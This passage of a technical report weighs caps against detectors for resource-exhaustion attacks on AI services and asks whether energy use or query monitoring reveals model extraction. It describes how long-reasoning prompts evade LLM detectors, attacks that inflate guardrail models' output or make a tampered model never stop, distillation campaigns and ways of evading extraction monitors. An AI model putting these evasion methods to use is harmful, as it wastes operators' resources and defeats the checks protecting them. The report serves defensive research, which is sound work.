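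An attacker who knows the rule can send two expensive requests from one account and then switch to another. In Nixon and colleagues' data, many users of one popular model became active at about the same time, and the researchers suggest that some people may have spread their traffic over several accounts because of the platform's limits. Honest customers can also use several accounts, so linked accounts are weak evidence of an attack.

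The operator can also gather evidence by running a flagged prompt again. If the first answer was long by chance, the second will probably be shorter. But a hard problem will probably produce long reasoning both times, and if the prompt came from an attacker, the operator would use energy on it twice.

### Slower queues, higher prices and human review

A mistaken flag does less harm if the system delays the request instead of returning an error. The system can put requests that use a lot of energy in a slower queue so that they don't hold up other users. Zhang and colleagues describe one defence that combines scheduling with a method that makes the model more likely to end its output. Delays add up for agents, however. Zhu and colleagues found that one instruction leads to 8.8 runs of the model on average, so ten extra seconds per run would add about a minute and a half to a task that normally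 takes just over four minutes, and about 14 minutes to the longest 1 per cent of tasks. The service still does all the work, so a queue protects other users without saving energy. An attacker can also fill the slow queue and keep the honest users in it waiting.

Charging more above the limit covers the provider's costs and lets honest users decide whether an answer is worth the money. Google already charges twice as much per input token for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts that exceed 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation, only the French prompt had passed that limit between turns 29 and 41, so each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one. The extra cost of working in French rose from 41 per cent of the total English bill to 112 per cent before falling back. Higher prices also help an attacker who wants to run up someone else's bill.

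Human reviewers can recognise a long report or a difficult proof, but at five minutes each, 10,100 flags would keep about 105 of them busy for an eight-hour day. In 99 of every 100 cases, a stranger would be reading an honest customer's private conversations. An attacker could add to the backlog by deliberately setting off flags from throwaway accounts. Sending reviewers only the accounts with three or more flags would reduce the number of reviewers needed in the Khmer example to about six. They would also soon notice that nearly all the account holders write in the same language, so the operator would know that the limit is at fault.

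## Is it better to cap the cost of a request than to detect an attack?

A cap is a fixed limit on the work a system will do for each request, such as a maximum of 10,000 output tokens. The operator can enforce it without deciding who is attacking, so an honest user who reaches it may lose an answer but isn't suspected of an attack. An energy threshold can work as a cap or as a detector, depending on whether the operator uses it only to stop requests or also to accuse senders.

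### The case for each

A limit of 10,000 tokens on a reply holds however an attacker words the prompt, whereas a detector can be evaded by someone who keeps rewording a prompt until it gets through. Gu and colleagues argue in their survey that a detector's error rate can grow as attackers adapt to it, while a cap's drawbacks depend only on where the operator sets it. A cap also works on a model that someone has tampered with, where an energy baseline can be misleading. One attack in the survey changes as few as one to four bits of a model's weights so that the model never ends its output, but an external token limit still cuts the output off.

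Caps harm honest users whose requests need more computation than the cap allows. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this effect in a system that screens web traffic, in which a fast model checks every request and sends suspicious ones to a slower second stage. Adding about 3,000 characters of padding to harmless requests made one fast model send 97 per cent of them to the second stage. If that stage can handle ten requests a second, about ten padded requests a second would fill it, compared with about 200 ordinary ones. A length limit would stop the padded requests, but it would also refuse 7 per cent of the distinct requests in the recorded traffic.

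A cap can even waste energy. Suppose an honest question needs 12,000 tokens and the cap is 10,000. The system stops 2,000 tokens early and returns no useful answer. If the user tries again and reaches the cap again, the system will have used 20,000 tokens on a question it could have answered with 12,000.

A perfect detector would let that question through. It could also identify a repeat attacker, which a cap on single requests cannot do. An account that sends 1,000 requests a day, all running to the 10,000-token limit, uses 10 million output tokens a day, as many as about 24,000 average requests on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied. Suspending the account ends the waste, at least until the attacker opens another.

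### Detectors that read prompts and answers

Detection is useful only if the detector works, and the published results for long-reasoning attacks are poor. Liu and colleagues tested their short, natural-sounding prompts on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B against three defences. The first, an input detector, flagged a prompt if it had high perplexity or if GPT-4o classified it as an attempt to cause excessive reasoning. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and is high for gibberish. The second defence examined the output, and the third blocked a request if either detector flagged it.

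| Defence | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Input detector | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Output detector | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Joint defence | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The joint defence blocked every prompt from two other attacks, AutoDoS and Engorgio, but the detectors largely failed on prompts that read like ordinary questions. Gu and colleagues take the results as a reason to doubt these particular detectors, which leaves open whether someone could build a better one.

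Even a low detection rate could expose a persistent attacker. If the joint defence had an independent 1.6 per cent chance of flagging each prompt, an account that sent 100 prompts would have an 80 per cent chance of at least one flag. But an attacker can keep reusing prompts that have already passed. The flags would also be weak evidence of an attack unless honest requests triggered them much less than 1.6 per cent of the time.

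Checking every request takes computation too, especially when the checker is a language model, and attackers can target the checker. The survey describes an attack that made guardrail models, which screen requests and answers for harmful content, generate 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual.

A cap limits the cost of these prompts without having to detect them. Their replies averaged 18,759 tokens, and a limit of 10,000 would shorten a reply of that length by 47 per cent. An operator who can have only one should choose the cap, because it sets a known maximum on the cost of each request, while a detector sets no maximum for the attacks it misses. An operator with both can set the cap high enough to leave most honest requests unaffected and use the detector to look for accounts that repeatedly reach the cap.

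*PD³F* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its software calculates a resource index for requests, uses the index to identify likely attacks and schedule the work, and ends excessive output early. Gu and colleagues tested it on six open models. They report no false positives on harmless requests and an increase of up to 500 per cent in the service's access capacity under attack. Harmless requests outside the test set could still produce false positives, however, and an attacker who knows how the index works may be able to write prompts that score as ordinary.

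### Budgets that a model can exceed

Some methods called reasoning budgets only encourage a model to write less. In one study that Gu and colleagues describe, telling a model to reason concisely cut the length of its responses by about 48 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy outside mathematics. But the model can ignore the instruction, and a malicious user can remove or change it. CoT-Valve, which adjusts the model's weights, shortened the reasoning on a set of school maths problems from 741 tokens to 225 and barely affected accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum length either. To guarantee a maximum, the serving software has to count the tokens and stop the model when it reaches the limit.

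According to the survey, *Conformal Thinking* (2026) stops a model's reasoning when the model is confident enough or when more computation seems unlikely to help, with a statistical guarantee that limits the risk of error. Easy questions therefore use little of the budget, and hard ones can use more. Like the conformal rule for thresholds, the guarantee depends on assumptions that an attacker may be able to break, for example by choosing questions that keep the model uncertain. The survey cites no test of the method against an attacker who adapts to it.

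A service with a fixed budget also has to decide whether to trust an answer that the model finished within that budget. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) proposes a method called Tail-CRC, which uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer. It withholds doubtful answers to keep the average risk of submitting a wrong one at a chosen level, so honest users sometimes get no answer. An attacker who fooled the method would gain no extra tokens, because the budget is fixed.

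### Where the limit has to go

A cap reduces the work of an expensive stage only if it applies before or during that stage. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work entering a stage from limits on the results leaving it. Their example is the object detectors described earlier, which propose many boxes and then compare them to remove duplicates. In tests by Monteuuis and colleagues, four attacks left between 152 and 300 boxes after this comparison. Lowering the software's limit on final boxes from 300 to 10 reduced that to between 6 and 8, close to the normal 5 or 6.

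The software applies that limit after it has compared the boxes, so the comparison may have taken just as much work as before, even though the result looks like a successful defence. The limit does help the next stage, such as a tracker, which then has fewer boxes to match. To reduce the comparison work, the operator has to limit the number of boxes before they are compared. Either limit can discard real objects. A maximum of 10 suited the test photographs but would be dangerous on a crowded street.

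A limit on output tokens restricts the work a language model does as well as the length of its output, because every output token takes another pass through the model. The software has to count tokens while the model is writing, including any hidden reasoning. If it lets the model finish a 30,000-token answer and then sends the user only the first 10,000, it saves almost nothing.

An output limit has no effect on the work of reading the prompt, which needs a separate limit on input length.

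Some systems limit elapsed time instead. Software from Ultralytics, which publishes the YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 detectors, abandons the remaining images in a batch once a time limit has passed. This controls the delay directly but leaves some images without results. It also makes the outcome depend on how busy the hardware is, so the same image might get a result on one run but not on another.

### How large a slowdown has to be to miss a deadline

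An attack can slow one part of a system enormously without making the final result late. Suppose the system normally takes time T and has a deadline D. One stage normally accounts for a share f of T, and an attack makes that stage take A times as long. If the stages run one after another and nothing else changes, the total time becomes

T × (1 + f × (A − 1))

The system misses its deadline only if this exceeds D, which Gu and colleagues rearrange as

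A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

If a stage uses 5 per cent of the normal time and the system's deadline is twice its normal latency, the formula gives 1 + (2 − 1)/0.05 = 21, so an attack must slow the stage more than 21-fold to make the system miss its deadline. For example, a system that normally takes 100 ms has 100 ms to spare, so a stage that normally takes 5 ms would have to take more than 105 ms. If the stage used half the normal time, slowing it more than threefold would be enough.

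This helps an operator decide which stages need a cap. If a stage already has a built-in maximum that keeps A below the value in the formula, no attack on that stage alone can cause a missed deadline. The formula covers only delay, and an attack can still drain a battery or run up a bill without making any result late.

### Caps and detection in the same tracker

In *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested the defence's caps and anomaly detector separately and together. With neither in place, the SlowTrack attack raised the average number of objects the tracker was following from 20.5 to 1,677.7.

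The caps were set at the 99th percentile of counts in ordinary video. In one video, they allowed at most 564 possible matches per frame. The detector compares the tracker's activity with its recent normal level. When activity looks abnormal, the detector limits how many new objects the tracker can create, and if activity stays abnormal, it deletes suspicious ones. The table shows average tracking time under attack and the share of frames that took longer than 50 milliseconds overall.

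| Defence | Tracking time (ms) | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 139.90 | 100% |
| Detection only | 44.18 | 100% |
| Caps only | 12.62 | 79.6% |
| Both | 6.27 | 0.7% |

Caps did better than detection, but neither was enough alone. The reported averages imply that a normal frame took about 40 milliseconds, of which tracking took 3.27, or 8 per cent. By the deadline formula, tracking would have to slow about fourfold to push an average frame past the 50-millisecond deadline. The caps alone held the slowdown to 3.9-fold, yet most frames were still late. The formula leaves out the time the attack added outside the tracker, which the averages imply was 2 to 3 milliseconds, enough to push the average frame past the deadline.

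A badly set detector can also reduce accuracy when no attack is under way. Without the defence, the tracker scored 57.57 on a standard accuracy measure. With it, the tracker scored 56.75 at the most cautious anomaly settings, 56.51 at the default and 17.43 at the most aggressive, where the detector treated nearly every frame as abnormal and deleted each new object as it appeared. Sparing new objects on their first frame and relaxing one deletion rule brought the score back to 56.99, so the caps were not the main cause of the drop. The survey's figures, given earlier, differ slightly but follow the same pattern.

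The tracker stayed fast under attack but was not useful. With the full defence at one cautious setting, it missed 12,047 of the 12,075 real object positions in the test video, compared with 8,263 without the defence, but the defence removed nearly all of the 189,508 false positions. Gu and colleagues argue that a prompt but poor result at least gives a vehicle's other systems a chance to respond. That is reasonable if the vehicle can recognise a poor result and has a safe fallback.

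A cap can also do more harm than the attack it stops. *TrackFlood* (2026) describes an attack on newer detectors that skip the comparison of boxes, so the extra work falls on the tracker. The paper's defence limits the number of detections in the whole frame and in each region. Gu and colleagues report that the attack lengthened total processing time by 8 to 17 per cent, and that the caps reduced this to between 1 and 3 per cent. But on one detector, the strictest cap let through only 42 per cent of the detections in unattacked video. The attack at that strength had not caused the system to miss any 33-millisecond deadlines, so an operator concerned only with deadlines would do better without that cap.

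### Limits for strangers

Caps can also depend on who sends a request. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which a small model on the user's device classifies an image and sends it to a larger cloud model only when it is unsure. By slightly altering images, an attacker raised the share that went to the cloud from 46.3 to 99.9 per cent without sending extra images. The cloud's workload only about doubled, but in a simulated service already near capacity, the delay for the slowest 1 per cent of legitimate cloud requests grew more than tenfold.

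Their defence, Bounded Escalation, limits each sender's cloud requests instead of trying to recognise altered images. Each sender gets an allowance of five requests, which refills at 0.69 a second. Signed-in customers also get reserved space in the queue and go first. An optional overall limit gives everyone who has not signed in a shared allowance of 20 requests, which refills at 14.95 a second.

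The overall limit guards against attackers who use many identities. In one minute, the individual allowance admits at most 5 + 0.69 × 60, or about 46, requests from one sender. An attacker with 250 identities could send more than 11,000 requests under that allowance alone, but the overall limit admits at most 917 from all of them. The next table gives results for a simulated attack that spread 25 cloud requests a second over 250 identities. The delays are 99th percentiles, in milliseconds, and cover only honest requests that reached the cloud.

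| Defence | All honest users | Signed-in users | Honest requests rejected, not signed in |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,738 | 1,738 | 0.8% |
| Individual allowances and priority | 1,600 | 77 | 2.8% |
| Overall limit added | 85 | 72 | 52.1% |

The overall limit cut the delay to 85 milliseconds, but it rejected more than half of the legitimate requests from people who had not signed in. These users sent about 6 cloud requests a second while the attacker sent 25, and the limit admitted about 15 of the 31. Because it did not distinguish between the two, it rejected roughly half of each. A good detector could have used the same capacity to admit every legitimate request.

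A rejected user still gets the small model's answer, so rejection does less harm here than in a service that returns an error. The researchers estimate that accuracy across all honest requests fell from 89.7 to 85.5 per cent. Signed-in customers already had short delays without the overall limit, so the limit mainly helps strangers whose requests get through and harms those whose requests are rejected.

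The same study tested twelve ways of cleaning images before the small model classified them, such as compressing them or adding noise. The best method reduced the share of images sent to the cloud to 85.6 per cent when the attacker ignored the cleaning. When the attacker adapted the images to the cleaning, at least 99.8 per cent went to the cloud under every method. Adapting the images would not have increased the number of requests that the overall limit admits.

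### What a limit on each request misses

A cap on each request doesn't limit how many requests an account can make, so an account can stay under the cap all day and still use a great deal of energy. The operator can add a daily allowance for each account, but like the individual allowances in Bounded Escalation, it does little against an attacker who opens hundreds of accounts.

Agents run into the same problem within a single task, since every call to the model can use the full token limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that agents with control of a computer may also start background processes that have no clear end. These can keep using the processor after the model has written its last token. An operator would need one budget for the whole task, including every tool and process it starts. The budget would have to be generous, because resource use varies widely among legitimate coding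 tasks.

Work can also pile up in a stage without a cap. Adapting TrackShield's caps to a second tracker cut tracking time under attack from 26.65 seconds to 10.94. The tracker spent about 10.85 of the remaining seconds identifying objects by their appearance, before the caps applied. The caps worked as designed, but the tracker was still far too slow for a vehicle.

In a chain of models, caps may only change the kind of damage an attack does. Gu and colleagues describe AESOP, an attack on a chain in which one model's results determine how much work the next ones receive. With limits on the queues between models, the operator had to choose between discarding 96.7 per cent of the data and letting throughput fall from 0.578 inputs a second to 0.006.

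The software that shares a GPU among customers is another weak point. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that long outputs alone can do little harm to other users. When 50 to 75 per cent of the requests to an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU were malicious, honest users waited only 3 to 5.7 per cent longer for the first token, and each later token took about 7 per cent longer. The vLLM serving software admits a new request as soon as any other finishes, so a long reply takes up one place without holding up the rest.

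This protection lasts only while the server has free slots and memory. The servers probably had less spare capacity in the tests by Li and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, where throughput fell sharply.

Memory runs short because the server stores intermediate results for every token of every active request. Once the memory is full, new requests have to wait, and a large one at the front of the queue can block smaller ones behind it. If the active requests then need more memory, the server suspends some of them and later has to reload or recompute their results. Wang and colleagues exploited this with an attack that made users wait 75 to 742 times as long as normal for their first token. It also cost the attacker 30 to 40 per cent less than existing attacks.

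Limiting the length of each reply helps only a little, because the attack depends on how much memory all the active requests use together. If a server has room for 400,000 tokens, 40 requests of 10,000 tokens each will fill it. Limiting each account to 5 per cent of the memory would force the attacker to use at least 20 accounts. The server could also let small requests go ahead of a large one waiting for space, but a steady stream of small requests could then delay an honest user's long document indefinitely.

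## Does energy use reveal model extraction?

A resource-exhaustion attack has to use a lot of energy to do damage, so a cap can limit it and a threshold can detect it. Someone copying a model only needs useful answers. If those answers take as much energy as everyone else's, an energy threshold flags the copier no more often than it flags an honest customer.

### How an attacker copies a model

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe an attacker who can query the target model but cannot see inside it, and who has a limited budget of queries. The attack usually goes like this:

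1. The attacker collects or writes a set of inputs, such as maths problems or photographs.
2. The attacker sends them to the target model and saves the answers.
3. The attacker trains a second model, the substitute, to give the same answers.
4. The attacker uses what the earlier answers revealed to choose more informative inputs, and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

The last step reduces the total number of queries. An attacker who wants to copy one skill of a language model can skip that step and send a ready-made set of questions.

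*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much training on a target model's answers can improve another model. Khilar trained a small language model on solved maths problems from a public collection, which stood in for the target's answers. Before training, the small model solved 3.5 per cent of a set of school maths problems. Training on 1,000 answers raised its score by 7.5 percentage points, 3,000 by 10.4, and 10,000 by 15.9. A different small model, which already had the skill, gained 9.8 points from 100 problems and nothing more from 900.

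These questions are short, and their answers are fairly short. Suppose a problem takes 100 tokens and its solution 300. If each output token counts as five input tokens, in line with commercial prices, the query is equivalent to 1,600 input tokens. The average reply to the reasoning attack by Liu and colleagues is equivalent to about 94,000. An attacker who pays by the token could buy about 59 worked solutions for the price of one such reply.

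Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that unauthorised distillation typically relies on fake accounts created with stolen credit cards, logins and API keys (the codes that give software access to a model), so price matters less to these attackers. Some of the campaigns in the report also aimed to collect the model's reasoning and its work on long agent tasks, which take many more tokens than a maths solution. Extraction queries can therefore use more tokens than ordinary ones, but they don't have to.

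### When extraction queries cost the same as honest ones

Suppose a threshold flags a share f of honest requests. If extraction queries have the same distribution of energy use, the threshold flags the same share f of them, so its detection rate equals its false-positive rate. In the precision formula given earlier, f then cancels out and leaves

precision = s

where s is the share of all requests that belong to the campaign. If one request in a hundred is part of an extraction campaign, one flag in a hundred is correct. The operator would do as well by picking requests at random, and moving the threshold up or down makes no difference.

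Khilar proves a more general result for groups of accounts. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, some group of honest accounts sends queries with the same statistical pattern as the attacker's, independently of the other traffic. Any test based on the queries that raises a false alarm in at most a share α of weeks can then detect the campaign in at most a share α/π of weeks. For example, if such a group appears in half of all weeks and the operator accepts false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks, such a test can detect the campaign in at most 2 per cent of weeks.

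The same limit applies to energy readings. The energy a request uses depends on the prompt, the answer and the state of the hardware, none of which changes with the sender's purpose. Energy readings also omit most of the queries' content, since a question about chemistry and one about tax law can use the same number of joules. A monitor that reads the queries can use the difference in topic.

When extraction queries typically use more or less energy than honest requests, a threshold catches somewhat more or fewer of them. The table uses the earlier long-tailed example distribution, with the threshold at the 99th percentile of honest requests. It assumes that extraction queries have the same spread around a different median.

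| Median energy of extraction queries, relative to honest ones | Extraction queries flagged |
|---:|---:|
| Half | 0.1% |
| The same | 1% |
| Twice | 5% |
| Three times | 11% |
| Five times | 24% |

Even with the threshold set at five times the honest median, about three-quarters of the extraction queries pass. If the campaign made up 1 per cent of requests, about 19 per cent of flags would be correct, and the rest would fall on honest customers with long tasks. An attacker who noticed the threshold could switch to shorter tasks. That would hurt an attacker who wanted long reasoning, but a cap would have the same effect without anyone having to interpret a flag.

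### Why security guidance groups the two attacks

OWASP's 2025 entry on unbounded consumption describes two ways of copying a model. An attacker can collect enough outputs through the API to build a partial copy, or use the model to generate training data for a different model. The same list includes floods of long inputs and denial of wallet.

Only some of the 15 controls the entry recommends, such as a quota on each user, help against both kinds of attack. Timeouts mainly deal with wasted computation. Hiding the detailed probabilities behind each answer makes the model harder to copy but saves hardly any energy. Watermarking leaves a detectable trace in a model's outputs, which helps to identify unauthorised use of them.

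OWASP also advises operators to log resource use and respond to unusual patterns. This is sensible for the group because most of the attacks in it use unusual amounts of resources. But the entry includes no measurements of extraction queries and no claim that they use more energy than legitimate ones. It supports quotas as a defence against the whole group but leaves open whether energy use can reveal model extraction.

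### Total use per account

An account's total energy use is a more plausible signal than the energy of a single request, because copying a model takes many queries. Reports of campaigns in 2026 give a rough idea of how many queries each account sent.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 exchanges per account. Moonshot's average was much higher. It allegedly collected over 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, or at least 3,400 each.

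Anthropic's September report describes further campaigns. The table gives averages for those with matching counts of exchanges and accounts. Both the counts and the attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the firms it accuses.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
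| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

As a rough comparison, users of the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied each sent an average of about 53 requests a day over a full year. Alibaba's accounts sent about 16 times that average on their busiest day, so a limit on total use would probably have caught many of them. Xiaomi's accounts sent about a quarter of the platform's average, and Moonshot's about a tenth.

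The Moonshot campaign comes close to the equal-cost case. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded to Claude requests that its customers had written for their own purposes, and saved at least some of the answers for training. Khilar considers such relays the hardest campaigns to detect because their queries may follow the same pattern as those of ordinary users. No one has yet tested this in a simulation.

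Other reports give less detail. According to the security publication Lawfare, Google described an attack using 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, half the number Shumailov and colleagues used in their work on Azure's translator. At about 250 joules per request, the average Luo, Li and colleagues measured in batches of eight, 100,000 requests would use about 7 kilowatt-hours, as much as a single 700-watt chip uses in ten hours. Gemini may need far more energy per request, but the total would still be tiny compared with a data centre's consumption.

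US agencies have described activity on a larger scale. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The news site MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. These figures are too vague to calculate an average per account.

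An operator can track an account's total use by counting its requests or tokens. An energy meter would add little except on a service that doesn't keep such counts.

A strict limit on total use makes copying a model more expensive, because the attacker needs more accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, or about 1.6 million a day. If each account could send only 53 requests a day, the campaign would need about 31,000 accounts active every day. That may be feasible, since Anthropic described in February a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The same limit would stop every honest customer who sends more than the average number of requests.

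Even an attacker with few accounts may not stand out. Khilar simulated a campaign in which 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week. Each sent about 33, as many as a typical honest account that week, so no account's total was unusual. Khilar also tried a monitor that measured the share of traffic from the busiest accounts. Its threshold was set to raise false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks, but it raised them in 14.2 per cent.

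### Averaging an account's energy use

An operator could also average the energy use of an account's requests, which can reveal differences too small to see in one request. The earlier formula for averaging readings gives a rough estimate of the smallest detectable difference. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and a detection rate of 90 per cent, 670 requests would be enough to detect a rise of about 15 per cent in typical energy use in the example distribution. With the 56 requests that each Moonshot account sent on average, the rise would have to be about 62 per cent.

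Those figures assume that all honest accounts have the same typical energy use, but it varies between customers, some of whom write in Khmer or summarise long reports. Suppose honest accounts' typical energy use follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with two-thirds of accounts within a factor of 1.65 of the median. To stand out at the same error rates, an extraction account would then have to use about six times as much energy as the median account. Collecting more requests from each account wouldn't help, because the remaining spread comes from real differences between customers.

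Timing is another possible clue. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic. Their energy use would presumably have risen and fallen together, but the request log shows the same pattern more precisely and also records who sent each request. Anthropic also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A rise in energy use on the new model would have been a poor clue, since honest customers also try new models on the first day.

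### Hard queries and early exits

Query difficulty might link extraction to energy use. HODA, a detector that Sadeghzadeh and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the "hardness" of queries to look for extraction. Khilar lists it among the defences that flag individual accounts with unusual queries.

A hard query uses more energy only if the model does more work on it, as a multi-exit network does on ambiguous images. Zhao and colleagues explain that attackers often probe a model's decision boundaries, where its answer changes from one label to another, which gives them a reason to send ambiguous images.

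An invented example shows how an operator could use a difference in computation between legitimate users' images and an attacker's. A classifier has one early exit after a quarter of its computation. 80 per cent of legitimate users' images leave there, so the average legitimate image uses 40 per cent of the full computation. Only half of the attacker's images leave early, which raises their average to 62.5 per cent.

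A threshold on single images works badly here, because flagging every image that goes through the whole network catches half of the attacker's images but also a fifth of everyone else's. Counting these images per account works much better. Flagging accounts where more than 30 of 100 images go through the whole network catches nearly every attacking account and wrongly flags only about 0.6 per cent of honest ones.

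At that false-positive rate, a service with 100,000 honest customers would still wrongly flag about 600 accounts. If there were ten attackers, fewer than 2 per cent of the flags would be correct. The estimate also assumes that honest customers all send the same mix of easy and hard images. A clinic that uses the service only for unclear scans would look just like the attacker and be flagged again after every hundred images.

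The operator wouldn't need an energy meter for any of this, because they can already see in the software which exit each image took. An attacker who knew the rule could mix in easy images to lower the expected share that run to full depth. If the easy images always left early, the attacker would have to send two of them for every three useful ones to lower that share from 50 to 30 per cent. That would increase the number of queries by two-thirds, and the extra queries would use the least energy.

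Language models also tend to use more energy on harder questions, because they reason for longer. But honest users ask hard questions too, and reasoning token counts measure the extra work more directly than energy does.

### Making users pay with their own computation

In 2022, Dziedzic and colleagues proposed a defence that makes copying a model require more computation. Before a user receives an answer, their computer has to complete a proof of work, a puzzle that takes time to solve but the service can check quickly. The puzzle's difficulty depends on how much information the query reveals about the model.

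The service has to estimate how much a query reveals before it can set the puzzle, and the user's computer then uses extra energy to solve it. High energy use is therefore a result of the service's suspicion and can't serve as evidence for it, unlike in threshold detection.

How well the puzzle deters copying depends on the attacker's resources. Suppose it adds a tenth of a second of computing to an ordinary query and ten seconds to a revealing one. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February required a ten-second puzzle, solving them all would take about 44,000 hours of computing, or under three weeks on a hundred processors. That could deter a student or a small company, but it would hardly hinder a laboratory with the hardware to train large models.

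Errors would harm honest users. If the service misjudged every query that a coding agent sent, the developer would wait about an extra minute and a half for an average instruction, as in the earlier example of a slow queue. On a phone, the puzzles would drain the battery, which some sponge examples are designed to do.

The puzzle also does little against forwarded customer requests. If these requests reveal no more about the model than an honest customer's do, they get the same easy puzzles, and the service can't make the puzzles harder for the attacker without also making them harder for honest customers. If the service keeps a running total of the information revealed to each account, an attacker can reset it by opening a new account.

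### What a direct test would have to show

None of these links is a test of whether energy readings can detect model extraction. In its September report, Anthropic credits account metadata, signals of irregular activity and classifiers trained to recognise extraction, and does not mention energy readings. Khilar tested query content and traffic volume, but not energy use.

A useful test would run extraction queries and honest queries through the same model, on the same hardware and under the same load. It should include several kinds of extraction campaign, because a set of maths problems, a long coding task and a forwarded customer request can differ greatly in energy use. The researchers should also report how many honest accounts the detector flagged and which customers they belonged to.

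The test should also compare energy readings with token counts, because on a language model the two largely measure the same thing. Energy would be worth measuring only if, at the same false-positive rate, it caught campaigns that token counts missed.

### How power readings can help an attacker

Energy readings can also help someone copy a model. In *Deep-learning Model Extraction through Software-based Power Side-channel*, Zhang, Ding and Fei used Intel's RAPL energy counters to recover the weights of small neural networks. In their scenario, the attacker controls the operating system and knows the network's structure but not its weights. The model runs in an enclave, a protected part of the processor meant to keep its contents secret even from the operating system.

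The attack exploits the step that sets negative values to zero. In the software the researchers studied, the processor does slightly different work for negative and positive values, so it uses a different amount of energy for each. The difference is far too small to see in one operation, so they made the processor repeat the operation ten million times and compared the total energy used with a threshold of 1,348 joules.

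A single reading gave the wrong sign 7 to 10 per cent of the time. The researchers report that averaging three readings reduced the error rate to 0.1 per cent. If the noise were independent and normally distributed, averaging three readings would reduce the rate only to about 0.5 to 1.3 per cent.

The signs show which artificial neurons are active. The attacker can then look for two nearly identical inputs that differ in the state of just one neuron, and work out the weights from how the network's output responds to each. Earlier methods could tell that some neuron had switched but not which one, so the number of queries they needed grew exponentially as networks got deeper. The researchers say that with the power readings they needed only 0.8 per cent as many queries as earlier work to recover a five-layer network. They also applied the method to LeNet-5, a small image classifier.

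A monitor that counts queries has much less to detect when an attack uses so few. But the repeated operations use a lot of energy, over 1,300 joules for each reading, which an independent power meter might detect. Monitoring software on the same machine is less reliable, because an attacker who controls the operating system can switch it off or change what it reports.

An ordinary customer of a cloud service can't carry out this attack, because they can't read the processor's counters or make it repeat an operation millions of times. The danger is greater for models on machines that someone else controls. An operator who installs energy monitoring should still restrict access to the raw readings and show customers, at most, rounded totals for whole requests.

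## How well do monitors that read the queries detect extraction?

Query monitors work much like energy thresholds, except that their baseline describes the content of customers' queries instead of the energy they use. Most of these monitors first turn each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that serve as coordinates, so that queries with similar content lie close together.

### Early monitors for image classifiers

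Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, described what they believed was the first general method for detecting extraction. It examines one client at a time:

1. For each new image, PRADA finds the closest earlier image from the same client that the model put in the same class, and records the distance between them.
2. When it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.
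3. It calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, W, which is close to 1 if the remaining distances follow a bell curve and lower if they do not.
4. It flags the client if W falls below a limit that the operator has chosen.

Distances between random points in a bounded space nearly follow a bell curve, and the researchers expected distances between honest users' queries to do the same. Extraction attacks at the time altered a few natural images by fixed amounts, so the same distances kept recurring.

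On a model that recognises handwritten digits, PRADA detected all three attacks tested and raised no false alarms. It flagged two of the attacks within 40 queries of their switch to artificial images. On a road-sign model, with the limit at 0.87, PRADA raised no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. At 0.94 it caught all four and raised false alarms in 0.1 per cent of blocks of 50 honest queries. That figure excludes honest queries from cars that photograph the same sign repeatedly as they approach it. These tightly clustered pictures set off many false alarms at the higher limit.

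PRADA's success depended on how attackers made their images. *ES Attack* (2020) tested PRADA on 300,000 images from a newer extraction method, and PRADA flagged none. *D-ADD* (2025) likewise concludes that PRADA's assumption suits attacks that mix natural images with synthetic ones. PRADA also needs about 100 queries from one client before it can detect an attack, and the accounts in the Moonshot campaign described earlier averaged 56 queries each.

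Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, introduced VarDetect, a monitor that compares each user's queries with the model's training data. It uses a neural network that reduces each image to 32 numbers. They trained the network to put the training images in one region and noisy versions of them in another, so they needed no examples of real attacks. VarDetect then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two groups of points differ, between a user's last 100 queries and the training images.

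The researchers tested the monitor on pictures of clothing, house numbers and road signs. With a limit of 0.5, it flagged all three kinds of attacker on all three collections and no honest users. At 0.25, it also flagged some honest users on two collections, because they sent pictures of related objects the model had not learned, such as unfamiliar road signs. At 1.0, it missed attackers on two collections who sent unrelated photographs. The results show only whether each type of user set off an alarm, so they give no false-positive rate.

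Blocking the flagged accounts reduced the accuracy of some copies much more than others. On the clothing images, it cut the accuracy of a copy trained with unrelated photographs from 81.1 to 12.2 per cent, but that of a copy trained with altered clothing images only from 84.7 to 75.5 per cent.

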